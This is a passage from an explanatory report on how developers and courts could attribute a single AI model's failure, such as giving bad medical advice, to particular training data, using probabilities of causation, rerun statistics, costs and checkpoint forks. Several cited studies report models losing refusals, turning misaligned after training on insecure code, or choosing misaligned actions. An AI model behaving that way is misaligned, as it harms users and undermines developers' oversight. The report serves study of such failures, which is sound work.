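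The problem is usually smaller when the data come late in training. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable during fine-tuning than new networks are at the start of training, so two continuations from a late checkpoint may be easier to compare than two complete runs. But more pretraining did not always help. When they fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, the last checkpoint was the least stable on two of five tasks. A version of OLMo fine-tuned on math problems also became less stable after longer pretraining in some cases. Before relying on a comparison between two continuations, a developer can make a tiny, unrelated change at the checkpoint and see whether the failure still appears.

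## What failure rates across runs say about one failure

An investigator who can't repeat the failed run exactly has to start new runs with new random draws. Suppose the developer does enough of these to know the failure rates accurately, and 80% of runs with the posts produce a model that gives the bad medical advice, compared with 30% of runs without them. The investigator wants to know how likely it is that the model that failed would not have failed if it had been trained without the posts.

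The failure rates rule out an answer of 50%, even though the posts raise the failure rate by 50 points. The rates are consistent with an answer of 70%, the share of runs without the posts that are sound, but they don't imply it.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, analyze this quantity as the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that a failure that occurred with X present would not have occurred without X:

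$$\mathrm{PN}=P(\text{no failure without }X\mid X\text{ was present and the failure occurred}).$$

Suppose there are 100 seeds, and each fixes all the random draws for two runs, one with the posts and one without. With the posts, 80 seeds fail, and without them 30 do. At most 30 seeds can fail both ways, because only 30 fail without the posts. At least 10 must fail both ways, because 80 and 30 add up to 110 and there are only 100 seeds. So of the 80 failures with the posts, between 10 and 30 would have happened anyway, and between 50 and 70 would not. Dividing by 80 gives a PN between 0.625 and 0.875.

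If $p$ is the failure rate with X and $q$ the rate without it, the same reasoning gives

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{q}{p}\Big)\;\le\;\mathrm{PN}\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\;\frac{1-q}{p}\Big).$$

Tian and Pearl show that nobody can narrow this range without more data or further assumptions. Ten seeds are enough to illustrate why. In the tables below, F marks a run that fails and S a sound one. Here every seed that fails without the posts also fails with them:

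| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the posts | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | S | S |
| Without the posts | F | F | F | S | S | S | S | S | S | S |

Of the eight seeds that fail with the posts, five are sound without them, so PN is 5/8, or 0.625. In the next table, only seed 8 fails both ways:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
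|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the posts | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | S | S |
| Without the posts | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | F | F | F |

Now PN is 7/8, or 0.875, although the failure rates are still 80% and 30%. An independent rerun fills in only one of the two cells in a column, so a developer who made thousands of reruns would learn the two rates more precisely but still not know which table was right. The same is true of a perfectly randomized medical trial, because PN depends on how each person's outcome with the treatment relates to their outcome without it, as *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) explains.

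### Assuming that X never prevents a failure

Researchers often get a single number by assuming monotonicity, also called "no prevention". In the example, this means that adding the posts never turns a failing run into a sound one. Every run that would fail without the posts then also fails with them, as in the table where PN is 0.625, and PN equals the lower bound:

$$\mathrm{PN}=1-\frac{q}{p}.$$

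Epidemiologists commonly report this figure as the probability that an exposure caused a case of disease. Tian and Pearl point out that it has this meaning only under assumptions that researchers rarely state, one of which is that the exposure never prevents the disease in anyone.

The assumption is plausible for some exposures, since it is hard to see how smoking would protect anyone from lung cancer. It is much less plausible for training data. Adding the posts changes the rest of training, so in some runs a model that would have learned the bad advice from other documents may not learn it. The posts could also prevent failures more directly, for example by making the bad habit so obvious that later safety training removes it.

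If adding the posts turns a share $d$ of all seeds from failing to sound, then

$$\mathrm{PN}=\frac{p-q+d}{p}.$$

With rates of 80% and 30%, $d$ can be anything from 0 to 20%, which again gives a range of 0.625 to 0.875 for PN. PN rises with $d$, so an investigator who wrongly assumes that the posts never prevent failure will understate the probability that the failed model needed them. The investigator can refute this assumption from the two rates only if fewer runs fail with the posts than without them. A developer whose software repeats runs exactly could estimate $d$ by running the same seeds with and without the posts, but could also rerun the failed seed without the posts to see directly whether that model needed them to fail.

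The range is often too wide to be useful. Suppose 50% of runs fail with the posts and 30% fail without them. Out of 100 seeds, anywhere from 0 to 30 could fail both with and without the posts, so between 20 and 50 of the 50 failures with the posts would not have happened without them. PN is therefore between 0.4 and 1. The posts make failure more common, but a model that failed with them could have had anywhere from a 0% to a 60% chance of failing without them.

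High failure rates both with and without the posts can narrow the range again. If 90% of runs fail with the posts and 70% fail without them, PN is between 0.22 and 0.33, so the failed model would probably have failed without the posts too.

### When each run's risk is itself random

The tables assume that a run's seed determines whether it fails. If GPU rounding still varies, a run with a fixed seed and fixed data has only some chance of failing. In 1989 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland studied the equivalent problem in medicine, where each person has only some chance of getting a disease. They showed that disease rates do not determine the probability of causation in this case either.

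The reason is that a rate is an average, while PN depends on how the risks vary from run to run. Suppose a given run has a chance $b$ of failing with the posts and a chance $c$ of failing without them, and that the two outcomes are otherwise independent. Averaging over runs gives

$$\mathrm{PN}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[b(1-c)]}{\mathbb{E}[b]}.$$

The three cases below all have average failure rates of 80% and 30%:

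| Runs | Chance of failing with the posts | Chance of failing without them | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 80% | 30% | 0.7 |
| One half | 60% | 60% | 0.775 for all failed runs |
| Other half | 100% | 0% | |
| One half | 100% | 60% | 0.625 for all failed runs |
| Other half | 60% | 0% | |

In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) work out this theory for outcomes that stay random even when every relevant factor is fixed. If there are no hidden differences between runs, PN is $1-q$, or 0.7 in the example. If there may be some, the range from 0.625 to 0.875 still applies.

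They also object to the usual no-prevention assumption in this setting. It requires every run to be either certain to fail with the posts or certain to be sound without them, which is a strong requirement for a partly random process. They propose a weaker assumption, stochastic monotonicity, under which the posts never lower any run's chance of failing. This is easier to defend for training because it still allows the posts to change a run's outcome by luck in either direction. Under this assumption, their formula gives a range of 0.625 to 0.775 for rates of 80% and 30%, and 0.4 to 0.775 for rates of 50% and 30%.

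When all runs are alike, $1-q$ does not depend on the failure rate with the posts, so PN can be high even if the posts don't make failure more common. An investigator who reports PN should therefore also report both failure rates.

### Further evidence about the failed run

Investigators usually know other facts about the failed model, and these can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) uses other measured characteristics to derive tighter bounds. In the last case in the table, suppose the higher-risk half of runs already tend to agree with users too readily at the last checkpoint before the posts appear. In that half, 100% fail with the posts and 60% without them, so both bounds equal 0.4. In the other half, 60% fail with the posts and none without them, so both bounds equal 1. By testing that checkpoint from the failed run, the investigator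 could replace a range of 0.625 to 0.875 with an exact value. The checkpoint has to come from before the posts, since the posts could have changed any later one.

The bounds also require that the presence of X be unrelated to how a run would otherwise have gone. This is true if the developer decides in advance which reruns get the posts, but it might not be true of past runs if engineers added the posts only when training was going badly.

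Records of such choices can be useful alongside an experiment, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The trial alone puts PN between 0.125 and 1. It also implies that if none of the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves had taken the drug, 28 of them would have died. Since 28 non-users did die, no user would have died without the drug. So the drug killed both users who died, and PN is 1.

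Sometimes the investigator isn't sure that the model trained on the posts, for instance because a filter may have removed them. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* handles uncertain exposure by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure happened, given that the harm occurred. If there is an 80% chance that the posts got through the filter, a PN of 0.625 becomes 0.5.

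### How climate scientists report such figures

Climate scientists also have to explain single events that could have happened by chance. The European summer of 2003 was probably the hottest since at least 1500. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) call whether greenhouse gases caused the heatwave, in a simple deterministic sense, an "ill-posed question", because almost any such event might have occurred in an unmodified climate. They instead used climate simulations to compare the risk of such a hot summer with and without human influence, and concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled that risk.

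The usual summary figure in this field is the fraction of attributable risk, $1-q/p$, which is the lower bound on PN. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, gave an average estimate of 0.75 for the summer of 2003, meaning that human influence had made such a summer four times as likely. The IPCC still held that scientists could attribute a change in the probability of an individual extreme event to outside influences, but not the event itself.

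Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, argue that this is too cautious. If emissions never prevent a heatwave, the same fraction is the probability (PN) that this heatwave would not have occurred without them. In their example, such a summer comes once in 1,250 years without emissions and once in 125 years with them, so PN is 0.9. They picked both frequencies from wide ranges, so the 0.9 illustrates the method and is not a firm estimate.

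They consider it physically unrealistic that a heatwave would occur without the emissions but not with them. But weather is chaotic, so this assumption seems open to some of the same doubts as in training. It matters less here because the heatwave is so rare without emissions. With these rates, PN is at least 0.9 even if emissions sometimes prevent a heatwave.

Hannart and colleagues also calculate the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the emissions would produce the heatwave in a year that would otherwise not have had one. It is only 0.0072. Emissions were very probably necessary for the 2003 heatwave, but they were far from enough to guarantee one that year. For at least one such heatwave in 200 years, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both about 0.8, under the simplifying assumption that the yearly risks stay constant.

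Rare training failures work the same way. If the posts raise the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, a model that was trained with them and failed would have had at least a 90% chance of being sound without them, even though 99% of runs with the posts are sound. Someone explaining that failure needs the probability of necessity, while a developer deciding whether to use the posts next time will care more about the probability of sufficiency.

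Climate scientists can get failure rates of this kind more easily than AI developers can. Hannart and colleagues say that researchers typically run 10 to 100 simulations for each condition. That is too few to count very rare events, so researchers fit a curve to the simulated temperatures and estimate the extremes from it. For a later study of deaths in the 2003 heatwave, researchers ran many thousands of regional simulations on volunteers' computers, according to *100s of deaths in two cities in 2003 heatwave*. Pretraining a frontier model even once can take weeks or months on a large cluster of expensive chips.

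AI developers could borrow the curve-fitting method by measuring how often each model gives bad advice, instead of only recording whether it fails. But the method would be unreliable if runs split into two groups, as the grammar models of Zhao and colleagues did. Developers have one advantage over climate scientists, because a rerun uses the same procedure that produced the failed model, while a climate simulation simplifies the Earth and can be wrong about it.

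### Legal standards of proof

In many civil cases, the claimant wins if the defendant's action more likely than not caused the harm. If this standard means a PN above one half, the lower bound meets it whenever $p$ is more than twice $q$. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required this doubling of risk and that the test is conservative. Failure rates of 80% and 30% pass the test, but rates of 50% and 30% do not, even though PN could then be as high as 1.

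Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, add that an exposure can contribute to a harm that would have happened later anyway. They imagine 24 people who get leukemia within 20 years of a nuclear test, 18 of whom would have got it in that period without the radiation. Only a quarter of the cases are "excess" cases, so no one passes the doubling test. If the radiation gave six people leukemia and did nothing to the other 18, it contributed to a quarter of the cases. But if it made everyone's leukemia come five years sooner, it contributed to all 24. In both scenarios, there are 24 cases with the radiation and 18 without it. Similarly, the forum posts might make a habit appear earlier in training, even though the finished model would have had it anyway. The posts would then not be necessary for the finished model's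 failure, though they might be necessary for a failure in a version released from an earlier checkpoint.

Some judges reject using group rates for single cases. Schachtman Law's *Substituting Risk for Specific Causation* quotes a US appeals court that in 1990 refused to let statistical estimates replace individual findings in asbestos claims. The court said such estimates "do not speak to a probability of causation in any one case". This is too strong as a general rule, because rates of 80% and 30% do imply a PN of at least 0.625 for a failed model about which nothing else is known. The court is right that evidence about the individual case can change the figure, as the checkpoint test does.

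European courts have been more willing to reason from groups to individual cases. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that if a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators fails much more often than normal, a court may treat each device in the group as defective without proof about that device. In 2017 the Court of Justice also allowed national judges to infer causation in vaccine cases from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

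The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) turns this approach into general rules for products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under Article 10, claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. But there are two situations in which a court must presume the causal link:

- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
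- Proof is excessively difficult for the claimant, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, and the claimant shows that the causal link is likely.

When proof is excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect itself if the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals, published by the Council of the European Union, give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of a complex causal link. According to the recitals, national law often requires a high degree of probability, so "likely" is meant to be easier to satisfy, though the directive attaches no number to it.

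These rules make run-to-run variation less of an obstacle for a patient who stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice. The patient has to link the chatbot's defect to the harm, but doesn't have to show how training produced the defect. If the case is plausible, the patient can also ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order could cover failure rates from reruns the developer has already done, but probably couldn't require the developer to train new models.

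The cause of the defect could matter if the developer had bought the forum posts from a supplier. Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective. If a court accepted that a batch of training data can be a component, it would have to decide whether the posts made this model defective. Failure rates of 80% and 30% would probably be enough to show that they did under a more-likely-than-not standard, but perhaps not in a country that requires a high degree of probability. The presumptions in Article 10 might not help, since they cover the link between a defect and the damage and do not mention the link between a component and the defect.

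## How many reruns a diagnosis needs and what they cost

So far the example has taken the failure rates as known, but a developer has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Suppose the developer trains three models without the forum posts and all three give sound medical advice. If the true failure rate without the posts is $r$, three sound runs in a row have probability $(1-r)^3$. This stays above 5% until

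$$r=1-0.05^{1/3}\approx 0.63.$$

At 95% confidence, the failure rate without the posts could still be as high as 63%. Ten runs with no failures would lower this limit to 26%, and 59 would lower it to 5%.

The model that prompted the investigation should not count as one of the runs with the posts. The investigator picked it because it failed, so including it makes the failure rate look too high. If two of four new runs with the posts fail, the estimate is 50%, and adding the original model would raise it to 60%.

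### Telling two failure rates apart

To show that the posts matter, the developer needs enough runs in each arm of the experiment (the runs with the posts and the runs without them). How many depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and 80% is a common target. If $p$ and $q$ are the true failure rates in the two arms, each arm needs roughly

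$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

runs. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% level and 0.84 from 80% power. For rates of 80% and 30%, this gives $7.84\times0.37/0.25\approx11.6$, so 12 runs per arm. A more careful version, which sets the cutoff for significance as if both arms had the same failure rate, gives 15. For rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives $7.84\times0.1375/0.0025\approx431$, and the careful version gives 435.

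| Failure rate with the posts | Without the posts | Runs per arm (careful version) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 15 |
| 50% | 30% | 93 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 1,060 |

Rare failures are the most expensive to study, even when the posts make them ten times as likely, because most runs in both arms produce no failure and so give the developer little information.

These formulas are unreliable for very small experiments, but for those we can count the possibilities. Suppose all three runs with the posts fail and all three without them are sound. If the posts made no difference, the three failures would all be in the same arm in 2 of 20 equally likely arrangements, a 10% chance. So no result from three runs per arm can reach the 5% level. With four runs per arm, the chance is 2 in 70, or about 3%. Four per arm would usually be enough for a failure that occurs in 99% of runs with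 the posts and 1% of runs without them, since there is then a 92% chance that every run with the posts fails and every run without them is sound.

Detecting a difference takes fewer runs than estimating the probability of necessity. Suppose 16 of 20 runs fail with the posts and 6 of 20 fail without them. The difference is clearly significant, and the best estimate of the lower bound $1-q/p$ is 0.625. But a standard 95% interval for that bound runs from about 0.24 to 0.81. The developer could be confident that the posts make the failure more common and still not know whether this model would probably not have failed without them.

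Most investigations also have more than one possible cause to consider. If the developer tests ten harmless batches of data, each at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have caused the behavior (assuming the tests are independent). A simple remedy is to test each batch at the 0.5% level. For rates of 80% and 30%, that raises the number of runs needed per arm from 15 to 25. Even if the ten tests share one set of runs with all the data included, they need 275 runs in total.

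### When each run has its own failure rate

The calculation so far sorts every run into failed or sound. Often, though, a model gives bad advice in some conversations and not in others, and this rate differs from run to run. An estimate of the procedure's average rate then has two sources of error. With $k$ runs and $m$ responses from each, its standard error is given by

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{km},$$

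where $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the standard deviation of the true rates across runs and $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the variation among one model's responses. Extra test prompts increase $m$, which shrinks only the second term.

Suppose the average rate is 30% and the rates of individual runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. Testing one model on 1,000 prompts estimates the average with a standard error of 10.1 points, and testing it on a million prompts only lowers this to 10.0. If the developer instead trains four models and tests each on 250 prompts, the standard error falls to 5.2 points with the same 1,000 prompts in total. Testing one model on many prompts measures that model precisely, but the investigator may mistake this for precise knowledge of what the training data does.

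In the refusal experiment, Chang and colleagues measured each of these parts. A corpus's average failure rate varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. Randomness in the sampled responses added only 0.15 points, so collecting more responses would have made almost no difference. An estimate of a corpus's average from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the standard deviation between the corpora themselves (3.5 points). As a result, 23.4% of comparisons between single models ranked their corpora in the wrong order. This share was 45%, close to chance, for corpora less than a point apart and 0.6% for those at least eight points apart.

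Three base models per corpus, each post-trained once, reduce the standard error to 1.99 points. Repeating only the cheaper stage helps less:

| Base models | Post-training runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 points |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 points |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 points |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 points |
| 12 | 1 | about 1 point |

Chang and colleagues calculated the last row from their variance estimates instead of measuring it. By the same calculation, reducing the error to one point requires at least eight base models, however much extra post-training is done.

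For measurements like these, the number of runs per arm depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$ between models and the difference $\Delta$ that the developer wants to detect:

$$n\approx2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma=3.44$, detecting a five-point difference between two corpora takes 8 models per corpus, and detecting a two-point difference takes 47.

More test questions do help when the test is very small. Madaan and colleagues found that on a test with only 100 questions, the margin of error for a single model was 8.3 points, while the standard deviation between their ten pretraining runs was 2.15. But much of that margin reflects which questions happened to be on the test. Much of this error cancels out when two models answer the same questions, so Madaan and colleagues recommend the spread between seeds as the better guide for comparing two sets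 of training data.

### An experiment whose effects were smaller than its noise

The formula needs a value for $\sigma$, and a few runs give a poor estimate of it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the August 2026 study of the 35-billion-parameter Greek models, shows how much this matters. Its experimenters spent several weeks treating flat accuracy scores as a data problem and built five more training sets to fix it. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The scores differed by up to 7.7 points, more than any effect they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

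The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points. The experimenters used the formula above with 90% power (which replaces 0.84 with 1.28) and calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm. An effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, and both numbers exceeded their budget.

Even those figures are uncertain, because with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. With these limits, the formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per arm for the 6.3-point effect. A developer who plans an experiment from three pilot runs could easily train far too few models.

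The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Two of the three scores were almost identical and the third was far lower, so the experimenters suspect that roughly one run in three fails. If so, the method that counts failed runs fits better. Showing that a change reduced the failure rate from one in three to one in ten would take about 48 runs per arm.

One accuracy effect did hold up in a comparison of 15 separately trained models, which showed a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training (p = 0.0008). This difference is no larger than the gap between two seeds, but chance is much less likely to produce it across 15 models than between two. Developers may be able to make similar comparisons using models they trained for other reasons, provided that no other difference between those models correlates with the suspected cause.

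### What one rerun costs

Pretraining takes much more compute than the stages that follow it. Each of the 25 MultiBERTs took about 1,728 TPU-hours to pretrain, or 43,200 for the set. Fine-tuning one of them for the standard tests took about 208 GPU-hours and 8 TPU-hours, including a search for good settings and five repetitions. For models with 1 billion weights, Chang and colleagues report about 745 H200 GPU-hours per pretraining run and about 30 per post-training run, a ratio of about 25 to 1.

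Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models for 50,000 steps each, at 4.3 seconds per step on 256 A100 GPUs. That comes to about 15,300 GPU-hours per run and 153,000 for all ten. Each run stopped at 210 billion tokens, while the first stage of Olmo 3's training used 5.9 trillion, so repeating the full training of a modern 7-billion-parameter model would take many more GPU-hours.

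Developers of frontier models rarely publish what a run costs. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. This 100-to-1 ratio was typical until late 2024, when developers found ways to make good use of much more post-training, so $2 million is probably far too low for a current reasoning model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, by which time the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

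The table below shows the cost of two experiments, one with 15 runs per arm (to tell 80% from 30%) and one with 435 (to tell 10% from 5%). The totals are rough because they use a GPU price of $1.50 to $3 per hour, which Denain and Wu (2026) assume for a comparable chip in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| What the developer repeats | 30 runs | 870 runs |
|---|---|---|
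| Post-training of an existing 1-billion-weight model | $1,400–2,700 | $39,000–78,000 |
| Pretraining and post-training at 1 billion weights | $35,000–70,000 | $1–2 million |
| Pretraining at 7 billion weights, 210 billion tokens | $0.7–1.4 million | $20–40 million |
| Pretraining and post-training of GPT-4.5 | about $6 billion | about $175 billion |

### Who can afford which experiment

A frontier developer could pay for 15 full reruns per arm, but $6 billion would be an extraordinary expense for one diagnosis. It is more than the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Budgets are growing quickly, though. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a figure that also covers serving its users.

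Developers already use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Reruns would have to compete with that work for money and chips. They would compete less if the models were older or smaller, since a laboratory with a million H100-class chips could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than a million such chips at the end of 2025.

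A developer can realistically repeat post-training many times, and can repeat pretraining many times for small models. At full scale, it might manage one or two pretraining reruns, which could reveal a failure that nearly always recurs but couldn't distinguish a 50% recurrence rate from a 30% one. If the suspected cause lies in post-training, the developer can start every run from the released model's base checkpoint. The result then applies to that checkpoint, and a base model from another pretraining run might respond differently to the same post-training data.

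Outside investigators can do a lot when the developer has published the weights and data. The study by Chang and colleagues used about 11,400 H200-hours on academic computing resources in Taiwan, which would cost $17,000 to $34,000 at the prices above. The cost was this low because the 75 base models already existed, and pretraining them again would have taken about 56,000 more hours.

Outsiders who have the weights but not the data can repeat post-training on their own examples. They can't remove the forum posts from pretraining, or even check that the posts were there. They can add similar posts to the training of an open model and measure the effect across seeds. This supports a type-level claim about that model and makes it more plausible that the forum posts had the same effect on the failed model.

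Investigators who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't rerun any of its training. They can measure how often it gives bad advice as precisely as their budget allows, but all their data comes from a single run, so they have no estimate of $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ for the training procedure. To get one, they would need the developer to share results from other runs, perhaps including some of the models it never released.

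## What can stand in for rerunning the whole training

A developer that can't afford dozens of full reruns can repeat only the last part of training, train smaller models, change one factor in a single new run, or get more information from the run it already has. Each of these tests something slightly different from whether the failed model would have been sound without the forum posts.

### Forks from a shared checkpoint

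In a fork, the developer copies a checkpoint and continues training each copy with one difference, such as whether the posts are included. The copies share everything that happened before the checkpoint, including any random effects, so early training can't explain why they end up different. A fork requires only the training that remains after the checkpoint, so developers can use it even on frontier models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. It shows how a later change affects a run that has already reached a particular state, but it can't identify causes from before the checkpoint.

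The copies can still drift apart by chance. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced a test for this, which Kwok and colleagues later adapted. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training both copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They called the copied network stable if error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights never rose more than two percentage points above the average error at its two ends.

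At the start of training, only the smallest network was stable. For the others, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. Two networks for small photos became stable after 1.5% and 3% of training, and two for the larger ImageNet photos after 16% and 20%. The results were the same when the researchers gave the copies of two networks a full-length training run from the checkpoint, so later copies weren't stable because they had less training left in which to diverge.

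A stable checkpoint is a better place to fork, but stability here refers to average error, so two copies forked from it can still answer a particular question differently. The developer should therefore also continue training several copies with the posts included, changing only the seed, and check how many show the failure. If three in ten of them don't, a single copy that was trained without the posts and doesn't show the failure is only weak evidence that the posts caused it.

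Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used forks to study the last data used in pretraining. They made six copies of an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, taken after 49 billion tokens of training. They trained each copy on a different data source for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. They then gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

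After fine-tuning, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. Preference optimization that rewarded helpful answers then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Both copies learned an arithmetic task equally well through reinforcement learning, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

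An investigator who forked the web copy after fine-tuning and applied preference optimization to only one branch would attribute the whole 32-point loss to that stage. The earlier fork shows that about eight of those points also depended on the last pretraining data. Both answers can be right because a loss can depend on two stages at once.

The order of the data mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both safety text and filtered web text. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 21 points when the safety text came last and by 36 when it came first.

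Lu and colleagues used three seeds only for the stages after pretraining. They trained each copy on its 500 million tokens once, so their standard deviation of 0.9 points around the eight-point difference leaves out chance variation from that step. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the difference reappeared in a separate copy trained on the safety text only once and in Pythia, another model family.

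However, the result depends heavily on the checkpoint. The difference was 9.1 points for the original fork on the full test sets, 3.0 for a fork at 504 billion tokens (with a standard deviation of 4.5), and about 0.5 for one at 4 trillion. A developer who forks an early checkpoint to study a small batch of data could therefore greatly overestimate the effect of the same batch on a model late in a long run.

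### Replays that locate when a failure became likely

Biologists have used forks from several points in time to learn when an outcome became likely. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all bred from one ancestor. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability to consume citrate, a nutrient that had been in its environment all along. It was still the only one to do so after 30 years, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

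The 12 populations resemble 12 training runs with different seeds. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) calls this design a parallel replay experiment. Only one population reached the outcome, which shows that the outcome is rare but not when it became likely in that population.

Blount, Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population in a 2008 study to find that out. No citrate users evolved from the ancestor or from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, so some change by generation 20,000 had made the ability more likely to evolve, although it appeared in the original population only around generation 31,500.

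An investigator could do the same with saved checkpoints, continuing each one many times with new random draws. Suppose 3 of 20 continuations fail from the checkpoint halfway through training, and 13 of 20 fail from the checkpoint at 60%. Something between the two checkpoints probably made the failure more likely in this run. If the forum posts appeared in that stretch of training, they may be the cause, but so may the other documents or the random draws. The investigator would then continue training from the halfway checkpoint with and without the posts.

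Replays can also help explain a single event. In the population that evolved citrate use, bacteria that could not use citrate coexisted with those that could for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, used replays to investigate why. If such an extinction recurs in most replays, the state of the population at the starting point made it likely, but if it seldom recurs, an accident is a better explanation.

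### Small models in place of large ones

A developer can also train many small models with and without the posts and assume that the result carries over to a large one. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often this assumption holds when choosing a training corpus. They pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 corpora, with three seeds. Except at the largest size, they stopped the second and third runs after a quarter of the target compute. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better large ones, judged by average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

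Comparing models with 150 million weights trained on different corpora correctly predicted which corpus was better for 1-billion-weight models in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

Some of the errors occur because one corpus overtakes another as models grow, and others are noise. Magnusson and colleagues found the two hard to tell apart. In the refusal experiment of Chang and colleagues, single models misranked corpora slightly more than 20% of the time even at the same size, so a 20% error rate does not necessarily mean that small models behave differently from large ones.

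How well small models predict large ones depends on the test. On one set of easy science questions, models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target model gave consistently useful predictions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that did better than trivial predictions were partly trained ones of the same size as the target.

The choice of measurement also mattered. Two programming tests were too hard for the small models, so counting correct programs revealed little about the corpora. When the researchers instead measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct program, the small models' scores identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs. An investigator could similarly study a rare failure by measuring the probability that a small model assigns to the bad medical advice, even if it almost never gives that advice. This doesn't always help,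 since results on two math tests remained unpredictable.

An investigator who tests only small models will miss a failure that appears only in large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion weights, so a developer who tested the code on small models might have judged it harmless. The 25 corpora also differ from each other far more than two corpora that differ by one batch of posts, and close comparisons are much harder to get right. Even a large experiment with small models supports only a type-level claim, because it contains no information about the random draws of the failed run.

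### Adding or removing one kind of data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied whether text about AI systems changes how models behave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, whose pretraining data differed in such text. The test questions described a scenario and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers generated the added documents from some of the questions and held the others back. The table gives results before post-training:

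| Pretraining data | Runs | Misaligned choices on questions behind the added documents | On held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 1 | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 1 | 31% | 22% |
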